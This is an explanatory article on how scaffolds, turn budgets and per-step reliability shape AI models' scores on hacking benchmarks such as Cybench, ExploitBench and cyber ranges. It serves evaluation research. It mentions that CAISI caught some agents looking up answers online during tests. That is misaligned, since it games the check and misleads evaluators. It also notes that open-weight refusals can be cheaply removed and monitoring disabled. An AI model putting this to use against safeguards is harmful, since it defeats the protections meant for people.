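# How agent reliability and scaffolding affect the hacking ability of AI models

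## Models, agents and tests of hacking ability

The hacking ability of an AI model is its capacity to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to gain access or control. Governments and AI companies measure it because it can help attackers break into a network and help defenders fix the weaknesses first. The models discussed here are large language models, which are programs that read and write text. On its own, a model can answer questions about an attack or write code for someone else to run, but it cannot access a network. To carry out an attack, it needs other software that runs its commands and returns the results. A score on a hacking test therefore reflects both the model and that software, and researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

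### From model to agent

Researchers call the software around a model its scaffold, or sometimes its harness. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes scaffolds as external structures that let a model use tools or break a task into parts. An agent is a model that takes actions in a loop inside a scaffold.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple agent that shows the loop. In one puzzle, the agent faces a small web server with a login page and has copies of the server's files. The scaffold first sends the model the goal and a list of the files. The model replies with a command to print one of them. The scaffold runs the command on a separate Linux machine and sends back the output, which contains an administrator's name and password. The model then writes a command that sends a request to the live server. The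 scaffold runs that too and returns the server's reply, and the model chooses what to do next. The run ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its turns.

Zhang and colleagues write one turn of this loop as three operations:

$$r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Act}(m_t)$$
$$s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$
$$m_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is the agent's memory at turn $t$, $r_t$ is the model's full response, and $a_t$ is the command inside that response. Running the command changes the state of the machine from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ and produces an output, $o_t$, which is added to the memory for the next turn. Only the first operation calls the model. Two agents that use the same model can behave differently because one keeps more in memory or has a tool that the other lacks.

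Tools are the most visible part of a scaffold. Zhang and colleagues gave their agent a command line and little else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a code editor and a terminal that could run several sessions at once, on a machine with standard security-testing programs already installed. A scaffold also includes a prompt, the standing text that contains the model's goal and instructions for how to reply. The *Cybench* prompt has the model reflect on the last output, update a plan, explain its next move and list its past commands before it writes a new one.

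A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so the scaffold has to manage its memory. The *Cybench* agent saw only its original instructions and its last three exchanges, and lost anything older that the model had not copied into its notes. Scaffolds for longer runs often use compaction, which summarises earlier work so that the run still fits within the limit.

A scaffold also needs a rule for when to stop. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 turns per puzzle. In a later test of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic allowed 300 turns and, in half of the runs, added a feature called AutoNudge, which sent the model a message to keep trying if it stopped early without full success. Some scaffolds also start helper agents, which are additional copies of a model that do part of the job and report back.

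Each attempt also has a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write (a token is a word or a piece of one). Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools, budget or extra training to bring out the most a model can do. A low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

### Closed and open weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and whoever holds them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them so anyone can download, run and modify it. Outsiders can build a scaffold around either kind of model. If the weights are open, they can also continue the model's post-training, the stage that follows the base model's initial training and shapes how the model reasons, uses tools and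 follows instructions. Some developers of closed models sell a restricted form of retraining.

Developers cannot easily withdraw a model once they have published its weights. AISI notes that basic techniques cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, that users can disable any monitoring, and that the developer cannot patch weaknesses in copies it no longer controls. If people outside the developer can make an open-weight model as capable as the best closed models, the closed models' safeguards protect less than they seem to.

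### Four kinds of test

The shortest tests consist of knowledge questions. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of many security tests, includes three such sets, SecEval (over 2,000 questions), CTIBench (over 3,000) and CyberMetric (over 10,000). These are static benchmarks, in which the model answers each question once and sees no consequence of its answer. The three other kinds of test are agentic benchmarks, in which the model must act over many steps in a working environment.

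Capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs, come from competitions in which people break into deliberately vulnerable programs to recover a hidden string, the flag. They are easy to grade automatically, since the agent either submits the right string or does not. Each task usually requires one skill and involves a few files of code.

In exploit development tests, a model starts from a flaw in real software and must produce an exploit, meaning code or input that uses the flaw to gain control. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a benchmark called ExploitBench for this. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. An automatic grader awards up to 16 marks per flaw for steps ranging from reaching the faulty code and reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code, so models get credit for partial progress. Anthropic reports that Claude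 Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 marks when it worked without nudges.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the agent must link many such steps. On "The Last Ones", a range that AISI uses, a complete attack takes 32 steps across four subnetworks and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. If an agent fails to get past an early machine, it doesn't reach the later ones.

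The tests require more linked steps as they progress from questions to ranges, but the number of steps only loosely matches how long people take. A single hard cryptography puzzle can hold up a strong team for a day because they are missing one idea, while a range may consist largely of routine moves, each of which an expert would find dull.

### Cybench

Among the CTF benchmarks, Cybench has the longest public record across generations of models. Zhang and colleagues took its 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024: 17 from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from Glacier and two from HKCert. Sixteen of the tasks are cryptography, eight web security, six reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), four forensics and four miscellaneous. Only two are exploitation in the narrow sense of taking control of a running program, so a high score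 is better evidence of skill at cryptography puzzles than of the ability to break into machines. The team wrote a solution script for every task and ran it automatically to rule out broken tasks as a cause of failure.

Cybench measures a task's difficulty by its first-solve time, the time that passed in the original competition before any human team solved it. These times range from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. First-solve time is a better measure than the organisers' points, which they assign before anyone has tried the task, but it is a rough one. For two competitions, Cybench took the times from automatic announcements on a chat server. For HackTheBox it used the earliest timestamp among the eight teams that had solved every task, and for the two HKCert tasks it estimated the times from the organisers' messages. The times may also include hours that a team spent on other tasks.

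Most attempts in 2024 failed, so Zhang and colleagues also split each task into subtasks, a sequence of smaller questions that leads to the flag. For the login-page puzzle, the agent must first name the file that holds the credentials, then find the file with the second flaw, and so on through five questions. This gives three scores. The unguided score counts flags the agent captured without help. The subtask-guided score counts flags it captured after working through the earlier questions. The subtask score is the average share of questions it answered correctly.

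Each of the eight models had one attempt per task. In unguided runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most, seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%), ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o with five. The three open-weight models, Mistral's Mixtral and two versions of Meta's Llama, solved two or three each. The time humans took to first solve a task predicted well whether a model would solve it. Between them, the models solved eight of the 11 tasks that had taken humans 11 minutes or less, and none of the other 29.

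Cybench tested eight models, five of them chosen because they led the ranking on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in August 2024. Those five solved between three and seven tasks. The ranking changed again when models were scored on subtasks. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the largest share of these, 46.8%, but solved only four full tasks unguided, three fewer than the best model. This fits the idea that handling the parts of a problem and finishing it are different abilities, but the evidence is thin because the gap is small and each model had only one attempt at each task.

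Scores then rose quickly. In late 2024, a joint test by the US and UK government institutes reached 26.5% with its best model, using a different scaffold and allowing 100 turns instead of the 15 allowed by Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic reported 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 100% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos Preview solved every task it faced in all ten attempts. In the April document, Anthropic also corrected earlier grading errors that had marked some right answers wrong. The table includes the values from that document's chart, as given in a web summary, *Section 3*.

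| Model | Tasks run | Success per attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 | 17.5% | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 60% | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 79% | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 93% | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, corrected | 35 | 89% | *Section 3*, from the April 2026 chart |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | 35 | 100% | *Section 3*, from the April 2026 chart |
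| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 100% | Anthropic, April 2026 |

Opus 4.5 gained ten points between its February and April entries because of better grading and perhaps because two tasks that Anthropic's infrastructure could not run were dropped. Such changes are far too small to explain the climb from 17.5% to 100%. But that climb does not reflect progress in models alone, since the tools and the number of turns also changed. Zhang and colleagues themselves called their scaffold "far from the capability frontier". They chose recent puzzles so that models would not have seen the solutions in training, but that protection weakens with each new model. CAISI also caught a few agents looking up answers online.

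Once models reach 100%, the test can't show whether one could solve much harder puzzles than another. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tie on the corrected Cybench chart, but on CyberGym, where an agent must reproduce known flaws in real open-source software, Anthropic reports 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. When Anthropic asked both to build exploits from a set of crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview used four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 used only one, and did so unreliably. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about its strongest models.

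### The claim in three parts

People who say that agent reliability and scaffolding matter as much as security knowledge are usually making three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

Long tasks can reveal differences between models that short tests hide. CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, at 90% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 91%. On a set of CTF tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46%. The two tests differ in subject as well as length, so DeepSeek's model may just know less about security. A comparison within hacking is better evidence. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that leading open-weight models matched closed models from four to five months earlier on 70 separate cyber tasks,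 but that the gap was wider on cyber ranges. The wider gap could come from errors that accumulate over many steps or from some skill that only the ranges require.

Showing that the scaffold changes the result requires an experiment that keeps the model fixed and varies the software around it. AISI ran such an experiment with one leading model and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found that the same change of scaffold could help one model and hurt another. The size of the effect, and whether it shrinks as models improve, are still in dispute.

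The boldest claim is that outside developers can close the gap between open-weight and closed models by building better scaffolds around open-weight models or by retraining them. The usual measure of this gap is capability lag, the number of months since closed models first reached an open-weight model's current level. AISI put the general lag at four to eight months, based on external data that was not specific to hacking. An effective scaffold does not necessarily shorten the lag, because it may improve a closed model just as much. If a team spends a month tuning the software around an open-weight model and then compares it with a closed model in a plain scaffold, some of the apparent gain comes from tuning that the closed model did not receive.

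## Why small differences per step become large ones over a long task

Two models can look almost equal on every single step of an attack and still finish it at very different rates. Simple arithmetic explains how. Suppose an attack has $n$ steps, an agent gets each step right with the same probability $p$ (its step reliability), the steps are independent, and one failure ends the run. The chance of finishing is then

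$$P = p^n$$

An agent with a step reliability of 0.99 finishes a 32-step attack, the length of AISI's range "The Last Ones", about 72% of the time. At 0.97 the figure is about 38%, and at 0.95 it is about 19%. A short test would hardly separate these agents. On 40 one-step questions, the best would average 39.6 right answers and the worst 38.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task can be before an agent's chance of finishing it drops to some level $s$:

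$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent has an even chance ($s = 0.5$) of completing a task of about 14 steps at a per-step reliability of 0.95, 23 at 0.97, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. When $p$ is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can complete at the same odds. By this formula, an agent that rises from 98% to 99% on a short benchmark can handle tasks about twice as long, even though progress on the benchmark seems to be ending.

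Early data on agents seemed to fit this explanation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reported that the models of the time finished almost all tasks that take a human expert under four minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours. METR thought agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. But longer tasks also tend to contain harder steps, so the drop alone does not prove that small errors caused it.

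### Recovering from errors

In the formula above every mistake is final, yet an agent that reads an error message can often correct its command and carry on. Suppose it notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors. A step then ends well either because the agent got it right at once or because it got it wrong and fixed it, so its effective reliability is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = p + (1-p)r$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.8$, this comes to 0.99. The chance of finishing a 32-step task rises from 19% to 72%, although the agent still makes first mistakes just as often.

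A scaffold can raise either number. It raises $p$ when it makes the right action easier to take, for example by providing a code editor in place of long typed commands, or a memory that keeps a password the agent found 20 turns ago. It raises $r$ when it helps the agent notice and fix mistakes, for example by returning the full error output, having a helper agent check the work, saving a copy of the files to go back to, or allowing more turns. Anthropic's AutoNudge also acts on $r$ by correcting one particular mistake, giving up too early.

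Better recovery also narrows the gap between models. With no recovery, agents with step reliabilities of 0.97 and 0.95 finish 38% and 19% of their 32-step attacks. If a scaffold lets both repair 80% of their errors, they finish 82% and 72%. But two models will rarely have the same repair rate $r$, since the scaffold only delivers the error message and the model has to interpret it. Some mistakes produce no message, such as wrongly ruling out a vulnerable machine. Others are permanent, such as crashing a service that the rest of the attack depends on.

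### The half-life hypothesis

Most tasks have no agreed number of steps. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length by the time a human would need instead. Ord proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in each minute of that human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with a half-life $h$:

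$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two.

The half-life corresponds to the 50% time horizon, which METR publishes for new models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR estimates it from more than 100 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. If Ord's hypothesis holds, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, the 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise, and took the fit as indirect evidence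 that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than they would under a constant risk of failure, possibly because people are better at correcting their mistakes.

Ord has since given up the constant risk. Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the overall time scale. The risk of failure stays constant if $k = 1$, falls as the task goes on if $k < 1$, and rises if $k > 1$. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For humans it was about 0.37. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the risk probably declines. Hamilton's Weibull curve fits the data about as well as the one METR uses, but the two differ greatly at high reliability.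 Ord noted that the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length METR's curve implies.

Neither version can show what happens inside a task, because each task in the data has only one length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same declining curve, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. If an agent fails 1% of steps on half of its tasks and 10% of steps on the other half, its average failure rate on the first step is 5.5%. After 32 steps, most of the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, and the average failure rate has dropped to 1.4%, although no task has become easier. Zhao also shows that these curves can never rule out a risk that rises within each task. The half-life remains a convenient rule of thumb, but a good fit to it is weak evidence that errors compound.

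### Experiments on long execution

Researchers have to score individual steps to see how errors build up. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models kept going for longer, even though the task required no extra knowledge.

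Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so $p$ was not constant. The cause could have been the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by changing the share of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. After a completely correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length caused some of the decline. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect, in which a model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make others, self-conditioning. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, handled a long correct record almost perfectly but still did worse after a faulty one. Where self-conditioning occurs, an early mistake lowers $p$ for the rest of the run, and the gap between a reliable agent and an unreliable one grows faster than $p^n$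 predicts.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the self-conditioning effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the record of their earlier answers was full of errors or correct. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning also lengthened the chain of additions a model could complete in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, completed at most six additions, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed over 100. At an accuracy of at least 80%, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Today's leading models reason in this way, so self-conditioning probably matters less for them than for the models Sinha and colleagues tested without reasoning.

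Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed agent runs on three more realistic benchmarks, and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled it. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because an agent may also repeat a mistake when it can't find a better approach.

The most effective remedy tested was to show the model only its most recent turns. This works for a running total because the latest value contains everything the model needs. But an agent attacking a network may need a detail from hours earlier, so its scaffold has to remove mistakes without losing facts. Asking models to recheck their previous answers had mixed results because the checks used up the available context and introduced new errors. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

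Zhao tested whether a step becomes harder because it belongs to a longer task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, did chains of small calculations in which each result fed into the next. When the task had 24 steps, 697 of 800 runs got all of them right. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, 573 runs got those 24 steps right. In a follow-up, Zhao traced most of the drop to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added 144 tokens. A second open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

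When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the task separately, starting from the correct intermediate result, the model's error rate returned to its short-task level. A scaffold that hands part of a job to a helper agent with a fresh context might have a similar benefit, provided the result it passes on is correct. Neither Zhao's experiments nor the running-total task involved tools or a live system, so the size of these effects in hacking is unknown.

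### Reliability and average success

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat reliability as something separate from accuracy, which is the average share of tasks an agent completes. They divide it into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changes in wording or tools, predictability (mainly whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules and how much harm results). Twelve metrics cover the four. The most relevant one here is outcome consistency:

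$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent solves task $t$. Suppose one agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves every task on half of its attempts. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each five times on every task in two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service. Reliability improved much less than accuracy over that period, and outcome consistency remained low even among the newest models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail, which suggests that $r$ is already high for faults that produce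 an obvious error. But many did worse when the same instructions were reworded.

An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so consistency is not the same as step reliability. An attacker who can make repeated attempts may need only one success, and so may not need consistency. Measuring consistency still helps to distinguish bad luck from a missing skill. The study used one scaffold per benchmark and no hacking tasks, so it cannot show how much of the inconsistency better software would remove.

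### When one step stops every run

Some steps of a real attack are harder than others. On "The Last Ones", the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time on 31 of 32 steps and 10% of the time on the other one. Its average step reliability is 96%, from which $p^n$ would predict that it finishes 29% of its runs, but it actually finishes 7%. Raising the 31 easy steps to 99.9% increases this only to 10%, while raising the hard step to 50% increases it to 37%. If the agent can never pass the hard step, more reliability on the other steps doesn't help it finish, and a scaffold helps only if it supplies the missing skill, perhaps through a specialised tool.

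Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. The imaginary agent that fails 1% of steps on half its tasks and 10% on the rest has an average step reliability of 94.5%. From that average, the formula predicts that it will finish 16% of 32-step tasks, but it finishes 38%, nearly all of them from the easier half. Average step reliability can therefore lead to an overestimate or an underestimate of how many long tasks an agent will finish.

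How far an agent got does not show which kind of failure stopped it. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11 of the range, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* left open whether the model lacked the security skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long effort. Evaluators can distinguish between the two by repeating runs and starting the agent at different steps.

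| What evaluators look at | If small errors accumulate | If one step is beyond the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where failed runs end | At many different steps | At the same step |
| Repeated runs | A few finish | None finish |
| The stalling step as a separate task | The agent usually passes | The agent still fails |
| A start just past that step | Progress improves a little, because fewer steps remain | The agent gets much further |
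| Better memory and error messages | More runs finish | Little changes |

Testing a step as a separate task is the most direct way to check whether an agent has the skill for it. An agent that passes the step from a fresh start but fails it 20 steps into an attack has the skill but loses it in a long run, as Qwen3-8B did in Zhao's experiment.

Repeated runs on METR's tasks show that a model's success depends a lot on the particular task. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have had the same outcome on only 3% of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian,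 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome. That figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length.

This clustering is consistent with blocking steps, but it would also appear if some tasks were moderately harder throughout. Six failures also don't prove that a task is impossible, since an agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt fails six times in a row about a quarter of the time.

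Both kinds of failure may appear in the same model. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 never got as far as running arbitrary code on any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the most capable models did so on 20 of them on average. Failing on all 41 looks like a missing skill. On the range, Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, so none of the 32 steps was entirely beyond it.

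## Benchmark comparisons that hold the scaffold fixed

Evaluators can compare models more directly by running them all in the same scaffold with the same budget. Any difference in scores then comes from how the models perform in that scaffold, though it may still reflect both security skill and reliability over many steps. CAISI publishes detailed comparisons of this kind.

### GLM-5.2 against three closed models

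CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table gives percentage scores with standard errors.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
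| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |

GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience are static benchmarks of science questions. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 is level with Opus 4.8 and within two points of Mythos Preview. The other four tests are agentic. In SWE-Bench Verified, the agent fixes reported bugs in open-source software, and in PortBench it rewrites a command-line tool in a different programming language. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult CTF challenges from an Arizona State University training platform, and the score is the share solved. On ExploitBench, which is built on flaws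 in Chrome's V8 engine, Mythos Preview scores 2.7 times as high as GLM-5.2.

All the agents ran in ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), a plain version of the basic agent loop. CAISI limited most tests by weighted tokens:

$$W = O + 0.23\,U + 0.02\,I$$

Here $O$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $U$ the number of unique tokens it reads, and $I$ the total it reads, including repeats. Repeats add up because an agent typically rereads its history on every turn. An agent that writes 300,000 tokens, reads a million tokens of new text and reads 20 million tokens in total uses 930,000 weighted tokens, just under the limit of one million that CAISI set for each task on CTF-Archive-Diamond. On ExploitBench, CAISI instead allowed 300 messages and turned on AutoNudge's reminders to keep going.

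CAISI also tried to keep other differences from affecting the scores. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check for configuration errors. It tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards off, so that blocked requests would not look like a lack of skill.

GLM-5.2 also trails Opus 4.8 on tasks that don't involve hacking, by 19 points on PortBench and 12 on SWE-Bench Verified. Some of its weakness on the security tests may come from being worse at long technical work in general. But PortBench is also private, so developers cannot tune their models to it as they can to a public test. And differences in knowledge may not show up on GPQA Diamond, because every model in the table scores above 90%.

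### How far models get with a browser flaw

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) scores agents on a ladder instead of pass or fail, because crashing a program and taking control of it require different skills, and counting a crash as a pass hides that difference. The agent receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix that V8's developers later made. These show where the flaw is, and the agent has to work out how to exploit it.

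The 16 marks form five tiers. Two are for running the faulty code and three are for triggering the flaw. Four are for limited control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to limit the damage from such flaws. Five are for access to memory beyond the sandbox, and the last two are for taking over the program, ending with arbitrary code execution. The grader uses new random values in each trial, so an agent cannot pass by memorising an answer.

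Lee and Brumley gave each model three 300-turn runs per flaw in a plain scaffold. They limited turns rather than money or time because prices and response speeds differ greatly between providers, so those limits would penalise some models for reasons unrelated to skill. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in at least one run.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Access beyond the sandbox | Arbitrary code execution |
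|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The gap widens with each tier. Mythos Preview triggered about 1.4 times as many flaws as GPT-5.5 but got beyond the sandbox on ten times as many. Most of the other models stopped at one particular tier. This pattern is more consistent with a step they were unable to do than with small errors adding up. Lee and Brumley also found that failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left, and concluded that the turn limit was not the main obstacle.

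Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2.6, scored 32% in the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not reach arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, but a model could score 31% just by triggering every flaw, which earns five of the 16 marks available for each. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier, so a difference of two or three points between reports means little.

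### One ability score per model

To summarise many benchmarks in one number, CAISI uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model completes the task is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties together, so a model gets a high $\theta$ by completing tasks that most models fail. This also lets CAISI compare models that were tested on partly different tasks. CAISI reports $\theta$ on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success on any task by ten.

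The phrase "any task" is a strong assumption. It follows from the formula, because the odds of success are

$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}$$

and the ratio of two models' odds depends only on their abilities. The model with the higher $\theta$ should therefore do better on every task, and by the same factor. CAISI's own scores fit this poorly. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are within three points of each other on ExploitBench but 22 points apart on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Mythos Preview beats GPT-5.5 by 16 points on ExploitBench and trails it by five on the CTF tasks. Five points is not far outside the margin of error, but a single ability would predict a clear lead for Mythos Preview on both.

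If hacking depends on two abilities, security skill $s$ and reliability $r$, a better formula would be

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(a_j s_i + b_j r_i - \delta_j)$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ measure how much task $j$ depends on each. One model might have $s = 2$ and $r = 0$, and another $s = 0$ and $r = 2$. On a set of tasks that depends equally on both abilities, they would receive about the same $\theta$. Yet the more skilled model would do better on a short, difficult puzzle, and the more reliable one on a long series of routine steps. Their relative $\theta$ would also shift if evaluators added more puzzles or more long tasks. A single score can rank models on a particular set of tests, but it cannot show which of the two abilities a weaker model lacks.

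The problem is greatest when there are few tests. UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's cyber ability ($\theta$) from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate is effectively a score for exploit development. They gave it a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the choice of tests

The choice of tests can matter as much as the scaffold. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, it reported that the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked tests because the model did badly on them.

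On CAISI's ability scale, which here weighted five subjects equally, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, which gives Opus roughly three times the odds of completing a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher on one set of high-school competition mathematics problems (97% against 92%) but lower on PortBench (44% against 60%). Its 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is less certain, because CAISI ran only some of those tasks and used the item response model to estimate the rest.

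Unreliability on long tasks cannot explain the whole eight-month gap, because DeepSeek V4 Pro also trailed GPT-5.5 by 46% to 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. CAISI used a version of the puzzles that the test's owners keep private. PortBench is also unpublished, so DeepSeek's model may do better on familiar kinds of test than on new ones.

### Where open-weight models score near the top

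A fixed scaffold can also produce a very different ranking. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) runs every model in a simple scaffold called mini-swe-agent. In the results of 5 November 2026, Wonder ranked first with 80.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol second with 78.0%. Kimi K3 scored 75.2%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 73.7% and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro 72.9%. The gap between Wonder and Kimi K3 is about six of the test's 116 tasks.

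CyberBench's tasks come from crashes that automated testing found in open-source software. In 60 of them, the agent receives a program's source code and must produce a file that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. In the other 56, it receives a file that causes a crash and must repair the program without changing its other behavior. Crashing a program corresponds to the second of ExploitBench's five tiers, and repairing one is defensive work. Kimi K3 can therefore be close to the leaders on CyberBench but far behind them at turning a flaw into control of a browser.

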